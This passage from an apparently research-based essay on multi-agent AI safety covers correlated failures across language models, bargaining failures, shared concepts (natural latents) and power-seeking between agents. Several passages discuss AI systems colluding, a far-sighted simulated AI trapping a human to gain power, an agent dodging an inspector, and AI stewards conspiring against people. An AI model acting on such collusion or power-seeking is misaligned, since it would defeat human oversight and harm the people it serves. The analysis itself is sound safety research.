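Knowing in advance which models fail independently would help. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict this for 38 models by compressing their answers to open-ended questions. If two answers take up much less space compressed together than separately, they share patterns that the compression program can reuse. After adjusting for character frequency, they found that pairs of models with fewer shared patterns also gave fewer of the same wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. The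 relationship was weak (a correlation of about −0.22, controlling for ability and similarity of meaning), but it ran in the same direction on all ten. Even the most different pairs agreed more than chance would predict, though the excess was about half as large as for the most similar pairs.

Similarity of meaning was a poorer guide to shared failures. In Tieman and Markou's data, pairs whose answers differed most in meaning shared about as many failures as pairs whose answers differed least. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported average similarities of 71 to 82 per cent between different models' answers to open-ended questions, but *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind* (2026) objects that such figures mean little without a demanding baseline.

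Developers could probably make models more varied if they tried. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) argues that the field mostly thinks in terms of single models, although diverse groups of agents are more likely to make major discoveries. Competition can also reduce variety, as betting does when it moves wealth to the most accurate forecaster.

### When agents misjudge each other

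Agents that differ may have trouble predicting one another, because two agents normally cannot both have complete and correct beliefs about each other. If the dam agent modelled everything about the canal agent, its model would have to include the canal agent's complete model of the dam agent. The dam agent's model would then contain all of itself plus the rest of the canal agent, which is usually impossible. Game theorists avoid this problem by assuming that every player starts with the same list of possible situations and the same probabilities for them, known as a common prior.

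Jesse Clifton, who studies conflict between AI systems, points out that agents from different developers may not have a common prior. Suppose the dam agent threatens to empty the reservoir before the growing season unless the canal agent pays it 20. The canal agent would lose 100 if the reservoir were emptied, and the dam agent's year would be ruined too. The canal agent doesn't know whether the dam agent can bind itself to carry out the threat. If it puts the chance above 20 per cent, it expects to lose less by paying than by refusing.

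If both agents put the chance that the dam agent's threat is real at 30 per cent, the canal agent pays and the reservoir stays full. If both put it at 10 per cent, the canal agent would refuse, so the dam agent doesn't bind itself. But if the dam agent thinks 30 per cent is the obvious figure and the canal agent thinks it is 10, the dam agent binds itself because it expects payment, the canal agent refuses because it expects a bluff, and the dam agent empties the reservoir. Both estimates may be reasonable, since agents have little evidence about each other's private commitments.

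The agents can't solve this by averaging the estimates they report, because the canal agent would gain by understating its own. Clifton suggests that developers agree beforehand on how to calculate the estimate from evidence both agents can see. This is less demanding than building the agents together, but it still requires rival developers to cooperate before any dispute arises.

Agents can also clash when they agree about the facts but have different ideas of fairness. In another of Clifton's examples, one of two agents has to give way in each round, and both suffer if neither does. If they take turns giving way, the first earns an average of 1.75 a round and the second 0.5. If the first gives way in 12 rounds out of every 19, they both average about 0.9. Either rule would work if both agents followed it. If the first agent takes turns while the second insists on equal earnings, neither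 will give way in some rounds.

### Concepts that different models share

Agents with different models may still be able to understand each other. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) works out when an agent can be sure that one of its concepts has a counterpart in another agent's model. A concept here is a latent variable, which an agent uses to explain its observations but doesn't observe directly.

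Suppose the dam agent and the canal agent both read two rain gauges at opposite ends of the valley. The two gauges' readings tend to rise and fall together because some seasons are wetter than others, and the dam agent has a variable for how wet the season is. Three conditions together guarantee that the canal agent can translate this variable.

1. **Agreement on observables.** Both agents give the same probability to every combination of readings from the two gauges.
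2. **Mediation.** Each agent's latent variables explain the whole connection between the gauges. Once the dam agent knows how wet the season is, for example, one gauge tells it nothing more about the other.
3. **Redundancy.** Either gauge's record is enough, without the other, to work out the dam agent's variable.

In symbols, X₁ and X₂ are the two records, and Λ is the dam agent's variable. Mediation means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. Redundancy means that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

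In the proof, mediation means that anything the two gauges have in common must pass through the canal agent's latent variables. Redundancy means that each gauge shows how wet the season is, so the canal agent's variables must show it too. The third condition is also necessary, given the first two, because the canal agent might use either gauge's entire record as its explanation. The dam agent's concept is therefore guaranteed to be recoverable from the canal agent's variables only if it can be recovered from either gauge alone.

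Real gauges would meet these conditions only approximately, but the theorem allows for small errors. Wentworth and Lorell work through a case where someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000. The second batch is nearly always enough to tell whether the first had more heads or tails, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same question. Temperature is a more familiar natural latent. It can be estimated from any small region of a gas at equilibrium, and distant regions have almost nothing else in common.

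The guarantee covers only things that both agents observe. If the canal agent has no data on electricity prices, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the dam agent can explain them to it. Small differences in prediction can also lead to very different natural latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives an example in which two agents receive a million bits through a channel. One is almost certain that the channel copies its input, and the other is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's theory a probability of about one in a million billion. The relative entropy between their predictions is only about 50 bits, but the first agent's natural latent contains a million bits of information and the second's contains none.

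Commenters reply that these agents have very different beliefs about the channel, and that agents trained on mostly similar data probably wouldn't differ this way. A later addition to the post describes how to construct latents that do carry over approximately, though the possible error grows with the number of variables.

Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that neural networks tend to develop similar internal representations. If they do, AI systems may understand one another better than their separate origins suggest. That would help them avoid accidental conflict, but designers couldn't rely on differences in the systems' concepts to prevent collusion. They would have to restrict what the systems can communicate.

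### When one agent's power costs another

Understanding each other doesn't stop agents from competing for power. Stavrianos, in a project that Alex Turner supervised, extended Turner's measure of power to several agents. An agent's power becomes the best result it could get given how the others behave, averaged over the goals it might have. If the agents' rewards always add up to the same total C, then

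Σ POWERᵢ ≥ C, summing over agents,

and the two sides are equal only when every agent is already responding as well as it can to the others.

Suppose the dam agent floods the river on either Tuesday or Thursday each week, and the inspector visits on one of those days. The agent scores 1 if it avoids the inspector, and the inspector scores 1 otherwise. If the agent always floods on Tuesdays and the inspector always visits on Thursdays, the agent has a power of 1 because it is already winning. The inspector also has a power of 1, because it could win every time by switching to Tuesdays. If they both choose days at random, neither can do better than 0.5, and their total power falls from 2 to 1.

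An agent can exploit its rival's mistakes, so power becomes scarcer as agents improve. An AI with a bad model would leave openings that a better-informed one would close, but people would have to notice them to use them. The theorem applies only to strict rivals and doesn't show who ends up with the power.

Edouard Harris and Simon Suo studied agents whose goals are unrelated but not opposed. In their simulations, an agent representing a human learns to pursue each of many possible goals on a grid as if it were alone. An agent representing an AI then learns its best response while the human's behaviour stays fixed. Harris and Suo calculated how much power each agent had in every arrangement of the two. On a grid of nine cells, agents with identical goals had identical power. When their goals were unrelated, the correlation between their power was about −0.5, even though neither could block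 the other. When Harris and Suo mixed the two cases, the conflict over power disappeared only once the correlation between the goals reached about 0.2.

*Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions* (2022) repeats the experiment in a maze of 31 cells, again with unrelated goals. The table gives the correlation between the two agents' power.

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents block each other |
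|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (discount factor 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (discount factor 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Blocking gave the short-sighted agents a shared interest in staying apart, since both lost options when they stood side by side. It also let a far-sighted AI gain by shutting the human in a dead-end corridor. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly at a discount factor somewhere above 0.9. Short foresight kept the AI from valuing this particular trap but didn't make the agents' interests more compatible overall.

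The simulated AI knows the human's behaviour perfectly, while the human learns without knowing that the AI exists. The results therefore reveal little about agents that model each other imperfectly. Harris and Suo acknowledged this when a commenter raised the case of two agents that want exactly the same house built but don't understand each other well. Each may protect itself and collect resources to make sure the house is built properly, and they may end up fighting over those resources. If so, differing models could cause a power struggle even between agents with the same goals.

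### How many have to agree?

Differences among agents can keep dangerous ones from working together, but they can also keep other agents from working together to stop them. Suppose ten stewards watch the river for an agent that takes too much water. Each relies on its own measurements and has an independent 90 per cent chance of recognising the problem in time. If all ten must agree before they can act, they stop the agent 35 per cent of the time. If any six are enough, they stop it 99.8 per cent of the time. The same calculation applies to a plot by the stewards against the people they serve, if each has an independent 90 per cent chance of joining. The plot is much more likely to fail if it needs all ten stewards than if it needs any six.

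Variety gives the most protection when a dangerous plan needs every agent's help, because any one of them can then stop it by refusing. Drexler's organisation works this way as long as people decide which plans go ahead and no part of it can act without the others. Variety gives less protection among Tang's stewards, because a rogue with its own resources can act alone, while the rest need a coalition to punish it. They have to recognise the offence, agree on how serious it is and share the burden of responding. A steward that measures only soil moisture may see nothing wrong while another fills a reservoir upstream. Giving all the stewards the same gauges and rules would make it easier for them to form a coalition against a rogue, but also against people.
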